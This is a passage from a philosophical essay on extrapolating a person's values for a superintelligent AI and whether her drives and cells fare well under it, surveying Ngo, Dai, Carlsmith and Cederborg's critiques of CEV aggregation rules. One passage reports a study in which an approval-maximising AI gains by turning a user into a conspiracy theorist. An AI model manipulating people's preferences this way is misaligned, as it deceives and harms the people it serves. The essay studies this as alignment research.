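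In those cases the earlier concerns mostly do well out of the change. The river gets more attention from an environmentalist than it did from someone who only liked that river. But in another of Ngo's examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is good only for its effects, and begins to lie whenever lying is useful. In the language of subagents, he writes, the parts may form coalitions that "give some shards almost no power". ("Shards" is another word for parts with separate motivations.)

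Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the preservation of the values one already has. Few people go as far towards simplicity as a strict utilitarian, and hardly anyone feels a need to systematise their taste in food. How much consistency an extrapolation requires therefore matters a good deal. If the woman only has to avoid contradicting herself, her love of painting can stay on the list beside everything else. But if all her values must follow from one principle, it can stay only if it serves that principle.

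A value can also be lost because it is the only one that doesn't fit with the rest, even if nothing is wrong with it. Ngo imagines an agent that has absorbed all but one of its values into a single broad value. The agent could then make itself much simpler by dropping the remaining one.

One commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that a rational agent would do any of this. If someone values three things for their own sake and finds a fourth that neatly summarises them, she has no reason to start caring about the summary. She might use it to make quick decisions, but she'd keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague for that. A person who believes in both honesty and kindness may have no way to decide when the two conflict, and may not even be sure what counts as a lie, and making these values precise enough to use can change them.

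Both seem to be right about some people. Ngo accepts that his account is speculative, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a person has lost a value or still holds it but is no longer guided by it. The new utilitarian may lie for good causes and feel wretched every time, in which case he still values honesty, but not enough to stop him from lying.

The same commenter described a simpler way to lose a value. A psychopath wants money and power, and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Killing would always lose him far more money and power than the thrill was worth, so he never acts on the urge. He may as well train himself out of it so that he no longer has to consider it. In the circumstances he expects, removing this part of him changes none of his decisions, so the part disappears without losing any influence. But if circumstances change, it can no longer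 affect what he does. The commenter thought that an agent could instead keep a trimmed version of the urge that became active only when it was strong enough to outweigh the agent's other wants.

Most values that are always outweighed are less alarming than this one. A busy parent who wishes to learn the cello may choose something else every day for fifteen years and then take it up when the children leave home, unless an extrapolation has already removed the wish because it never prevailed.

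### Parts that a person disowns

Fred's hatred of Steve was left out of his extrapolated wishes because Fred wished he were someone who hated nobody. More information alone might not have removed it. Suppose a woman bears a grudge against her sister because she believes her sister sold their late mother's ring. If the sister never sold it, learning this will probably end the grudge, much as the shark figures ended the fear of swimming. If the sister did sell it, the woman may keep the grudge however much she learns. She may still decide on reflection that she'd rather have a sister than be angry about a ring, and wish the anger would go away. Similarly, a smoker who knows everything about cigarettes can still crave them and wish he didn't.

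moridinamael suggests a test for deciding which parts an AI should ignore. It would take each subagent in turn, ask how all the others would feel if that one got what it wanted, and add up the answers, perhaps giving more weight to those that would suffer. It might then disregard any subagent with a very low score. The essay's own worry about this is that sex might fail the test, along with the wish for status and the wish to win, although few people want a future without them.

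Another problem with the test, at least from the parts' point of view, is that it doesn't count what the part being scored would lose. Suppose that the woman's affection for her sister scores the grudge at −3, her wish for quiet family dinners scores it at −1, and her pride scores it at +1. The total is −3, so the AI ignores the grudge. This may be the right way to decide what is good for the woman, but it doesn't show whether the decision is good for the grudge.

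Lukas Gloor, who has written essays on metaethics, gives an account that makes such losses easier to defend. He sees much of the mind as machinery for meeting needs, with subsystems that propose ways to do so. A life goal begins as part of this machinery, but the person comes to care about it apart from her reasons for adopting it. A doctor may have gone into medicine to win her father's approval. Thirty years later, her father is dead and her work impresses nobody, but she still wants to cure people. She identifies more with her long-term plans than with the need that started them, and she can choose such a goal without expecting it to give her the most satisfying life. On this view, she makes no mistake if she lets the goal override the need.

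Gloor also thinks it isn't fixed in advance whether a wish, such as one for adventure or children, is a bias or a basic value. That depends on the person's other wishes and on how she sees herself. Someone choosing between skiing and a weekend at home can describe staying in as cosy or as lazy, and the description helps settle the matter. He acknowledges that this freedom also makes it easy to rationalise. Given enough time, an extrapolated self could presumably dismiss almost any inconvenient need as laziness.

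Quintin Pope's theory gives the parts a more secure position. One of his collaborators summarised it as the view that a person's values are bargains among fairly simple circuits in the brain, which generally preserve themselves by influencing what the person will experience later. The woman's grudge may preserve itself by making her ignore her sister's calls, so that she never hears anything that would soften her. If Pope is right, an extrapolation that began by removing the unpopular parts would remove some of what the woman's values consist of, so it would work out what somebody else wanted.

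The two accounts give different answers about the doctor. Suppose that her old need for approval now makes her miserable at work. On Gloor's account, she may regard it as left over from the past. On Pope's, it is still one of the parties whose bargaining makes up her values, and she can't leave it out just because she can state her long-term plans more clearly. But bargaining doesn't protect every part either. Stronger circuits could form a coalition to remove a weak one, as happens whenever somebody gives up smoking. Pope's theory explains why a part would resist removal, but it doesn't establish that the part has a right to stay.

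### Is it better to accommodate a part or to suppress it?

If people did badly whenever they suppressed a part, a wise extrapolated self would have a self-interested reason to look after its parts. Some therapists believe something like this. In Internal Family Systems therapy, which Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, the client treats each part as having a protective purpose. She might ask a fear what it thinks would happen if it stopped protecting her, and then look for a less exhausting role for it.

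Few randomised trials have tested Internal Family Systems therapy. In a trial reported in 2013, Nancy Shadick and colleagues randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of the therapy or to an education programme. The therapy group had less pain and better physical function at the end. A year later they still reported less joint pain and fewer symptoms of depression, but they had no lasting advantage in anxiety or disease activity. Nobody in the trial received a different kind of therapy, so it can't show that talking to parts was what helped. Shelley Haddock and colleagues compared Internal Family Systems with more established therapies in a 2017 pilot study of 37 female college students with depression. The students improved about as much with either, but a study that small could easily miss a real difference.

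The best-known evidence against suppressing thoughts comes from the "white bear" experiments. Psychologists ask people not to think about a white bear, then let them think about anything. People who suppressed the thought often report having it more in this second period than people who never tried to suppress it. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reviews this research and finds the evidence for this rebound unconvincing. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium rebound on average, but between 18 and 46 per cent of the results they covered were in the opposite direction. In one of the three, the effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias in small studies.

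Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested suppression on people's actual fears. During the COVID-19 pandemic they recruited 120 adults from 16 countries and trained them by video call for three days. Each person first listed 20 feared events, 36 neutral events and 20 hopes, with a cue word for each. The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to suppress some of their fears and 59 to suppress neutral events as a control. In each trial the cue appeared for four seconds, and the person had to keep looking at it while stopping any thought or image of the event. They did this 36 times for each event.

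Straight after the training, people remembered fewer details of the feared events they had suppressed than of comparable events they had not, and pictured the suppressed events less vividly. Of the 61 people who suppressed fears, six found them more vivid than before, but five said the same about fears they hadn't suppressed. Participants also reported less anxiety and depression after training, and the improvement in depression was still there three months later. People with high anxiety or symptoms of post-traumatic stress benefited most.

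By then, however, the suppressed fears were no fainter than the others, though both kinds were still less vivid than before the training. The lasting benefit for depression therefore can't have depended on the suppressed fears staying weaker than the rest. People may have gained a skill they kept using. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, a 2024 article about treating traumatic memories, notes that more than 80 per cent reported long-term use of the technique in their own lives.

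Niczyporuk concludes that suppression can work in healthy people, and that whether it benefits them depends on the person and the situation. Accommodating and suppressing may also be compatible. *Taming the white bear* (2023), a set of experiments on resistance to being told what not to think, suggests that people can suppress a forbidden thought more easily once they give themselves permission to think it. None of these studies randomly assigned people to accommodate or suppress their fears and compared the results, so they can't show which is better for the person.

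These studies provide even less evidence about what is better for the fear. Mamat and Anderson asked participants about their anxiety, depression, worry and well-being, and counted a fainter fear as a good result. If we judged how well the fear fared by whether it survived, the same result would count against the training. If we judged it by whether the fear succeeded in preventing disaster, we'd have to know whether people who stopped picturing a disaster also stopped guarding against it, and so suffered it more often. The arthritis trial has the same limitation, since it measured patients' pain and mood. A therapist could ask a client to fill in a questionnaire on behalf of her fear, but the client would still be answering, and she has her own reasons for wanting the fear to be content with its new role.

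### When a faithful extrapolation conflicts with a part

The woman can lose her grudge in two ways. If she learns that her sister never sold the ring, the grudge was about a wrong that didn't happen. Its end then defeats no purpose that could have survived the truth, so the grudge fails only on survival. If her sister did sell the ring and the woman forgives her anyway, the grudge fails on success as well, and this failure can't be explained by a mistake about the facts.

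A faithful extrapolation therefore conflicts with a part's aims if the part would still want something different after every relevant error was corrected, and if the extrapolated self chooses an outcome in which the part achieves less than it would have at the baseline. This can happen because the extrapolated self disowns the part, or because it likes the part but gives it too little weight. It can also happen to cells, which have no say in the choice, if the extrapolated self is merely indifferent to them.

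Whether recovery serves a craving still depends on the measure. Suppose the man who has used heroin for ten years would die of an overdose within months without the extrapolation. His extrapolated self wants him to stop. If he does, his craving may trouble him for another twenty years without ever being satisfied. Recovery would then serve the craving on survival, because the overdose would have ended it along with him, but on success it would be close to the worst outcome for the craving.

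## Why the outcome for the parts is often left open

The conclusion that recovery would defeat a heroin craving assumed that the man's extrapolated self wants him to stop. That is easy to believe about heroin, but in many other cases it is unclear what an extrapolated person would want. Even a clear wish can leave someone else to decide what happens to a part.

### Which part has the preferences?

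In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes an imaginary agent with two subagents, as a test for anyone who proposes to extrapolate people's wishes. The "master" stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. It can't move the body, but it controls the "slave", or conscious mind, by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing what it wants. The slave decides what the agent does and says. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has made it want, and it doesn't know that the master exists.

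One of Dai's examples is a number theorist whose master gave her a love of mathematics as a way to gain status. She suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that she should go into politics and philanthropy. She doesn't know that her master has changed her interests because it now expects more status and power from politics.

Suppose an AI extrapolates her wishes the day before this happens. If her real preferences are the master's, her love of mathematics is only a tool, and a better-informed version of her would drop it for politics immediately. If they are the slave's, she would presumably be horrified to learn that she was about to lose it and would want the AI to protect it, so it might last for life. An AI that extrapolated her conscious mind a week later would protect her interest in politics instead.

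Dai saw reasons for both answers. Minds contain many routines that pursue subgoals, and we don't usually count those subgoals among a person's real preferences, which suggests that it's the master's goals that matter. But only the slave is conscious, which favors the slave's goals. He also considered a compromise between the two, though he wasn't sure what would justify it.

The model is a caricature, and there is little evidence that a person's drives plan as cleverly as the master does. But even though Dai specified how the agent works, there are still at least two reasonable answers to the question of whose preferences to extrapolate. A scan of a real person's brain might therefore not settle the question either.

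Someone who could observe only a person's behaviour would have even less evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, includes all her biases and mistakes, and turns R into a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether someone who knew π perfectly could work out R.

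Behaviour alone doesn't determine R, because every possible R fits the behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, such as one that ignores R and always produces π. Scientists often deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and showed that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help. The simplest pairs include a person who wants nothing and acts as she does anyway, and a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what she does. Any sensible pair also has an opposite, (−p, −R), which is about as simple. It produces the same behaviour because the person wants the reverse of what we thought and plans backwards.

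Suppose a man stays late at work whenever a colleague asks him to. In one explanation, staying has a reward of 1, going home has a reward of 0, and his planner picks the higher reward. In a second explanation, staying has a reward of −1, going home has a reward of 0, and his planner picks the lower reward. Both predict that he stays. But if an AI corrects his planner to pick the higher reward, he stays under the first explanation and goes home under the second.

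The backwards planner is far-fetched, but a more plausible explanation also has him going home. Perhaps he would rather spend his evenings with his family, but a fear of disappointing people distorts his choices. An AI that treated his eagerness to please as something he valued might find him more colleagues to help, while one that treated it as a bias would help him say no. How this part of him fares depends on whether the AI counts it as a preference or an error, and his behaviour is the same in both cases.

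If we ask him which explanation is right, his answer is also behaviour, so we can use it only if we assume that he is sincere and knows himself fairly well. In Dai's model, the subagent that answers questions is unaware of the other one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree that someone is acting against his own interests, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1984 research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

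The result about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The paper's further claim that sensible explanations are more complicated than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. But the problem with the man at work depends on neither, because it arises whenever two plausible explanations fit what he does.

### More than one fully informed self

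Even if everyone agreed about what a person wants now, different ways of improving her knowledge might lead to different wishes. Theories like Railton's consult a fully informed version of the person, and Rosati (1995) calls them "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They are attractive partly because the adviser seems able to compare very different lives, such as a nun's and a racing driver's. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains that the adviser must grasp these lives imaginatively as well as intellectually.

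In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this is unworkable. Some lives feel as they do partly because the people living them don't know the alternatives. An adviser who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has known only one. She could instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But it is doubtful that anyone could absorb so many lives at once and still give trustworthy advice.

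Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that idealisation removes limitations that do much to enable us to value things as we do. Sobel also pointed out that an idealised adviser might regard her ordinary self's life much as we regard life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, advice that would be very bad for the woman's cells if she followed it.

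How someone learns a fact can also affect what they want. Loeb (1995) raised this as a problem for Brandt's test of confronting desires with the facts. A photograph of a slaughterhouse may put someone off meat even if a page of statistics about it would not.

The order of learning can have even larger effects. Suppose a woman wants both solitude and company, and decides to try a year in a remote cabin and a year in a shared house. If she starts in the cabin, she grows to love the quiet and then finds the shared house unbearable. If she starts in the shared house, she makes close friends and then finds the cabin lonely. Either way she spends a year in each place and is glad to have learned what suits her. But her wish for company almost disappears in the first case and is well satisfied in the second.

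If there were a correct answer about which life was better for her, we could say one order had misled her. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that no such independent answer exists, because something is valuable for a person only if, and because, an idealised version of her would value it. He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no false statements or logical errors. The altruist now thinks it would brainwash him, but after reading it he would think it had enlightened him. Whether his idealised self would still be an altruist therefore depends on whether the idealisation includes reading the novel.

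The person's own attitudes might seem to provide a way to choose the procedure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "meta-preferences" for preferences about one's preferences, such as a wish to be free of a racist instinct. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. A man might want to enjoy opera, but not to acquire the taste through subliminal messages.

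But meta-preferences can conflict. A woman with a justified grudge against her sister may wish she were more forgiving, but may also despise people who let themselves be talked out of their anger. Whether the grudge survives depends on whether the procedure follows her wish to forgive or her wish to stay loyal to her feelings. We can't resolve this by asking which wish she would prefer after idealisation, because we haven't yet chosen how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the disagreement by voting under the best procedure.

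Requiring her to approve of the procedure afterward doesn't help much. As Carlsmith points out, someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

The usual conditions of idealisation, such as calm, full information and plenty of time, also reflect meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. The woman's faint wish to be more forgiving may therefore not justify removing an intense grudge. How strong the wish has to be is another choice about the procedure.

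Rosati makes a related objection to Ideal Advisor accounts. A person's ideal of what she wants to be like may conflict with her current motives, so she may have no reason to accept advice from someone who starts with those motives and only adds information. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count such ideals among her motives. This seems right, and it gives the woman's wish to forgive some influence over the result, but it doesn't determine how much weight that wish should have against her grudge.

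Another reply limits how far the adviser can depart from the actual person. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what a fully informed self can reasonably want someone to want depends on what it could reliably convey to her. This would exclude advice she had no way of understanding, but it wouldn't give her a reason to prefer the cabin or the shared house, since she could understand the case for either.

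Most philosophers who idealise preferences have a good reason, so the difficulties may not justify giving up idealisation. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. On a theory that used only her present wishes, the marriage would be good for her.

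The most hopeful reply is that different procedures might mostly converge. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and the woman would presumably want food, sleep and medical care in both the cabin and the shared house. Convergence therefore seems more likely to help organs than drives, because almost any life requires her heart, while her possible selves differ about whether they want company.

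If her idealised selves don't converge, we could say that neither life is better for her. This may be the correct theory of her well-being, but she still has to choose where to live. Carlsmith concludes that people can't simply find out what their idealised selves want, and must partly decide who to become. If so, nobody can tell how well her wish for company will be met until she decides.

### What a settled wish leaves out

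Yudkowsky's terms "spread", "muddle" and "distance" describe several of these difficulties. The woman's choice of home shows spread because her extrapolated wish depends on unpredictable details. Spread can remain even when the odds are known, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The man who stays late at work has a muddled wish if he resents staying but would feel just as bad if he left.

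An extrapolated wish is at a short distance from the present person if they would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and at a medium distance if they would agree only after long education and argument. Yudkowsky put Fred's wish to spare Steve at a medium distance. A wish is at a long distance if the present person would find it incomprehensible. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines to a world of happy puppies and can't explain why.

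Even a wish with no spread or muddle and very little distance can leave the fate of a part open. Suppose a woman wants a dentist to take out a healthy but awkwardly placed wisdom tooth. No amount of reflection would change her mind, and she doesn't care what happens to the tooth. If the dentist throws it away, its living cells soon die. If he sends it to a laboratory, technicians can freeze some of its pulp cells, which may outlast the woman. Both outcomes fully satisfy her wish, so the dentist decides what happens to the cells.

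A superintelligent AI that rebuilt or replaced someone's body would make many choices of this kind. Yudkowsky noticed a similar gap in an AI that gives each individual what that individual would want. Such an AI would consider nothing outside an infant unless the infant's extrapolated wishes required it to, and an infant may have no wish to become an ordinary adult. For the same reason, an AI that followed only the woman's wishes would have no instruction about the cells in her tooth.

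Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, provided that the wishes were fairly predictable and consistent and no strong disagreement opposed them. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If the wishes were too chaotic, the AI would leave the problem pending, consult a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

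Later in the same essay he withdrew the rules about agreement from the AI's initial design, because they might make mistakes in that design too hard to correct. He had written the rules for agreement between people, but we can apply the same idea to the different selves one person might become, and ask whether it would protect her parts.

Requiring a person's possible extrapolated selves to agree would sometimes protect the person's cells from drastic changes. If 60 per cent of a woman's possible extrapolated selves wanted to upload and 40 per cent were appalled, the AI would leave her body alone and her cells would go on living. But if all of them wanted to upload, the rule would permit it, because only the cells would lose out and they have no extrapolated wishes that could count as disagreement.

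The rule does nothing for a part that is already doing badly. Suppose a woman has untreated high blood pressure, and half of her possible selves would take tablets for it while the other half would refuse long-term medication. The AI holds back, and the high pressure keeps damaging her kidneys. Whether caution is good for a part therefore depends on what would happen to it if nobody intervened.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar limitation in a formal model of AI systems that can change what people want. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he never wants to see them, but once he believes them he always wants more. The situation is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no policy is best according to every set of preferences he could come to have.

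If the system adds up Bob's approval at each step, it loses 100 points on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one. Over three steps, it comes out ahead by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such systems and found problems with all of them. Some led to undesirable influence, and others were so cautious that they often counted only doing nothing as optimal, which suits Bob in this example but wouldn't suit the kidneys.

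It is still possible to say something definite about a part when the person's wishes are uncertain. Call an extrapolation admissible if it fits both a reasonable account of what she wants now and the stated idealisation. Each admissible extrapolation, *e*, leads to a wish, and O(e) is the set of outcomes that would fully satisfy that wish. The set contains more than one outcome if she doesn't care about some of the details. Part *i* is then

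- served under every admissible extrapolation if wᵢ(x) > wᵢ(B) for every outcome *x* in every O(e);
- served under none if no outcome in any O(e) meets that condition;
- served under some if at least one outcome meets it and at least one doesn't.

Suppose the woman who might end up in the cabin or the shared house also has a blocked artery, an awkward wisdom tooth, and a fear based on a false belief. Both of her possible selves would have the artery treated and the tooth removed, and both would lose the fear. The baseline is her present life continuing without these changes.

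| Part and measure | If she prefers the cabin | If she prefers the shared house | Served under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (survival) | Better | Better | Every extrapolation |
| Wish for company (success) | Worse | Better | Some |
| Cells in the tooth (survival) | Depends on the dentist | Depends on the dentist | Some |
| Mistaken fear (survival) | Worse | Worse | None |

The woman's two possible selves disagree about where to live, but both choices are good for her heart. They agree about the tooth, but that doesn't settle what happens to its cells. Learning more about her, or letting her decide, might resolve the uncertainty about her wish for company, but it wouldn't help with the tooth, because she has no preference about what the dentist does with it.

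These classifications depend on which extrapolations are admissible. Admitting another one can move a part from "every" or "none" to "some", but never back. If we also admit an extrapolation in which the woman uploads and gives up her body, her heart moves from "every" to "some". Someone who promises that her extrapolated wishes will be good for her heart therefore has to justify excluding that extrapolation.

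## Rules that would give parts a say, and the parallel with humanity

A woman's extrapolated wishes might be bad for her heart, but a rule could limit what anyone may do to her parts in carrying out those wishes. People have worked out such rules mostly for a larger case, in which an AI acts on the wishes of all humanity and the parts needing protection are individual people. In the 2024 debate, Thomas Cederborg brought up cells because he thought the two cases were alike.

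### Gregg's cells and humanity's members

Cederborg returned to the uploading case in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), this time with a man called Gregg who would prefer his cells not to stay alive afterwards. Anyone who takes the cells' deaths as proof that the extrapolation was faulty has confused finding out what Gregg wants with keeping cells alive. Cederborg thinks people make the same mistake on a larger scale when they assume that an AI that correctly did what humanity wanted would be safe for each human being.

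Cederborg also says the two cases differ because Gregg exists before anyone extrapolates him and can object to the result, whereas billions of people have no joint opinion until someone chooses a rule for settling their disagreements. They disagree about that rule too. Different rules produce groups that want completely different things, and none of these groups existed beforehand to complain that a rule misrepresents it.

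This makes the parallel with cells less exact. Nobody chose how Gregg's cells would produce his wishes, but somebody has to choose how individuals' wishes will produce a group's wishes, and could choose a way that is good for the individuals.

The commenter who compared people to cells in the 2024 debate thought that people serve their own interests as part of a group, just as cells do as part of a person. This is usually true, but a group's decisions depend on what its members want, and cells have no wishes. Someone who hates a plan can vote against it, go on strike or bargain, while a cell can at most make the person ill. A person's neglect of her cells is therefore weak evidence about how a group would treat its members.

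Drives are a better comparison than cells because they influence what the person decides. The woman's wish to paint was one of the three parts whose scores counted when she chose between jobs, yet it still lost three of its five points when the scores were added up. This example supports Cederborg's claim that what a group wants need not be good for each member, without relying on the comparison with cells.

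### Indifference and hatred

Cederborg also makes a much stronger claim, that almost anyone should expect an AI that carried out humanity's wishes to be worse for them than extinction. The example of Gregg's cells can't support this, because indifference usually does nothing worse to a cell than kill it. An outcome worse than extinction is much more likely if some people want others to suffer and the rule for combining wishes gives those people enough influence.

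There probably are such people. Cederborg points out that many say heretics deserve eternal torment, and some of them must mean it. A participant in a later discussion cited survey results in which over 16 per cent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant joining them in hell. Over 20 per cent said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, and longer reflection might change many minds, but it would be surprising if it changed all of them.

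The damage these people could do depends on the rule. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent. Many voting theorists accept the Condorcet criterion, which requires that an option win if it beats every other option head to head. Any AI that satisfied this criterion would hurt the minority, however little the majority cared. In ordinary politics the majority would probably drop the idea because persecuting half the country risks a civil war, but an all-powerful AI on the majority's side would remove that risk.

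An AI could add up everyone's utilities instead, but it would first need a common unit. One proposal is to rescale each person's utilities so that they have the same variance across the options. Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to a man who cares about only one option and finds all the others equally worthless. With N options, the standard deviation of his utilities is about 1/√N of the gap between his best and worst outcomes, so after rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, that gap is about √N. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly from worst to best, the gap is only about 3.5. If eight billion people with evenly spread utilities all thought his favourite was the worst option, his preference would still outweigh theirs if there were more than about 8 × 10²⁰ options, and an AI that could redesign the world would have far more than that.

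Rescaling would have a similar effect inside one person. Suppose a woman has 10,000 options for how to spend the next year, and only one would satisfy an obsession of hers. The obsession could outvote 28 ordinary drives, even if all 28 ranked that option last.

One part of a person may also hate another. A student's perfectionism might want her laziness punished as well as overcome. After an idle afternoon, she cancels a dinner she was looking forward to, although this gets no work done. But perhaps she is only trying to deter the next idle afternoon, so the example doesn't show that one drive wants another to suffer for its own sake.

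### A rule against making anyone worse off

An obvious protection is to allow only Pareto improvements. Under one proposal, an AI that serves humanity would compare every option with a world without superintelligent AI and exclude any that would leave someone worse off, such as torturing heretics.

Cederborg argues that for a large group this rule excludes every AI. Suppose one believer thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no such AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Suppose also that one heretic would rather have no AI than be punished. Any AI, however clever, either punishes the heretic, which makes the heretic worse off, or doesn't, which makes the believer worse off.

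A commenter replied that people who dislike each other can often still make a deal. For example, nine heretics and one fanatic might have a button that can produce 20 cakes. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he gets and loses a point for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains two points and every heretic gains one. Ill will therefore rules out a Pareto improvement only if someone has an objection that no amount of cake can outweigh, as Cederborg's believer does.

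The commenter then suggested changing the baseline to a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that the believer couldn't object to its mere existence. Cederborg answered with a second believer, who doesn't count a permanently inactive AI as an agent and so objects only once it acts. The commenter eventually agreed that Pareto improvements were very unlikely. The argument depends on such people keeping their views under extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that no Pareto improvements exist, but it needs only one believer and one heretic out of billions.

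The number of parties therefore matters a great deal. Suppose each of *n* parties independently has a probability *p* of an objection to the plan that nothing could outweigh. The probability that nobody objects is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight billion people and a *p* of one in a billion, the chance that nobody objects is about 0.03 per cent. With ten drives and a *p* of 5 per cent, it is about 60 per cent. Real objections aren't independent, so these numbers are only rough, but the rule is probably much more practical for a person's drives than for humanity.

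A rule that no part may end up worse off than it would have been anyway is unworkable for cells. If a woman goes for a walk instead of staying indoors, the sunlight kills some skin cells that would otherwise have lasted until the evening, and nothing can compensate them. Almost any change of plan is worse for some of her cells, so the rule would forbid nearly all changes, including giving up a habit that was slowly killing most of them.

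### A parliament with an imaginary lottery

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliament for someone who is undecided between moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what she should do. Yudkowsky later applied the idea to humanity in an encyclopedia entry, with delegates who represent extrapolated people. The delegates negotiate as if one randomly drawn vote would settle the matter, although it won't. This gives a majority of 51 per cent a reason to compromise, because it believes it has a 49 per cent chance of losing everything.

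Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) considers what happens if a few delegates represent fanatics who want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. The other delegates believe there is a small chance that a fanatic's vote will win. To remove that chance, they will agree to a lesser punishment for the people they represent. The worse the fanatics' first choice, the worse the punishment their delegates can get the others to accept.

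Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the entry in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the others. They would rather hand over the entire future and get nothing. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, the lottery would be worth −9.01, and they would accept a punishment nine times as bad as heaven is good.

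*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an earlier forum post, had already raised the question of what would happen if delegates blackmailed each other. The fanatics are a harder problem because they really want hell for everyone else, whereas a blackmailer would usually prefer not to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the imaginary lottery as the starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

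Without the lottery, a majority of 51 per cent could again do what it liked. Cederborg thinks the flaw went unnoticed because the parliament was designed for the moral theories of one person, and few people take seriously a theory whose aims include hurting the other theories.

The parliament could work badly for a person's drives, because Yudkowsky's note also covers agents that do terrible harm to others without aiming at it, and some drives fit that description. Suppose the man with a heroin craving has ten drives with equal votes. If the craving alone decided what he did, he would soon be dead, which is worth −20 to each of the other nine. If any of the others decided, each of the nine would get 1. The lottery is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1 to each of them, so they would agree to a lifetime of steady heroin use if that was worth −1. The craving gets this concession because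 of the harm it would do if it decided alone, even though it doesn't aim to harm the other drives.

Another proposal is a parliament of one person's possible selves. A computer would simulate several versions of her, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade. This might help the woman whose wishes depended on whether she lived first in the cabin or in the shared house, since her two selves could agree on a cabin near friends. It would not help the cells in her wisdom tooth, because neither self cares about them.

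### A say in what others want for you

Cederborg's remedy for the parliament is to limit which preferences count. The AI takes a preference about a person into account only if the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of its counting. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics then doesn't count, so their delegates have nothing to threaten anyone with. In his 2025 essay, Cederborg argues more generally that an AI is safe for individuals only if each person has a meaningful influence over which preferences about her it adopts, though he says this is not sufficient for safety.

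The 2023 version of the rule has at least two gaps. Concern for Steve is enough by itself, so people sincerely worried about his soul could have the AI change his religion without his approval. The rule also covers only preferences about Steve, so it may not protect him if everyone else wants a reservoir in the valley where he lives but has no wishes about him.

The second gap matters more for cells. In the 2024 version of the uploading case, the person is indifferent to her cells. Her wish to live on a computer isn't about them, so the rule doesn't exclude it. Gregg, however, would prefer his cells dead. That preference is about them and shows no concern for their well-being, so an AI that applied the rule to his cells would ignore it. The AI would then have no instruction to kill the cells, but it would have none to feed them either, and they would die soon after Gregg stopped eating.

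If any wish that affects a cell counts as a wish about that cell, nearly everything Gregg wants would have to either benefit each cell it affects or have that cell's approval. The rule would then be about as restrictive as allowing only Pareto improvements.

### What could a drive or a cell approve of?

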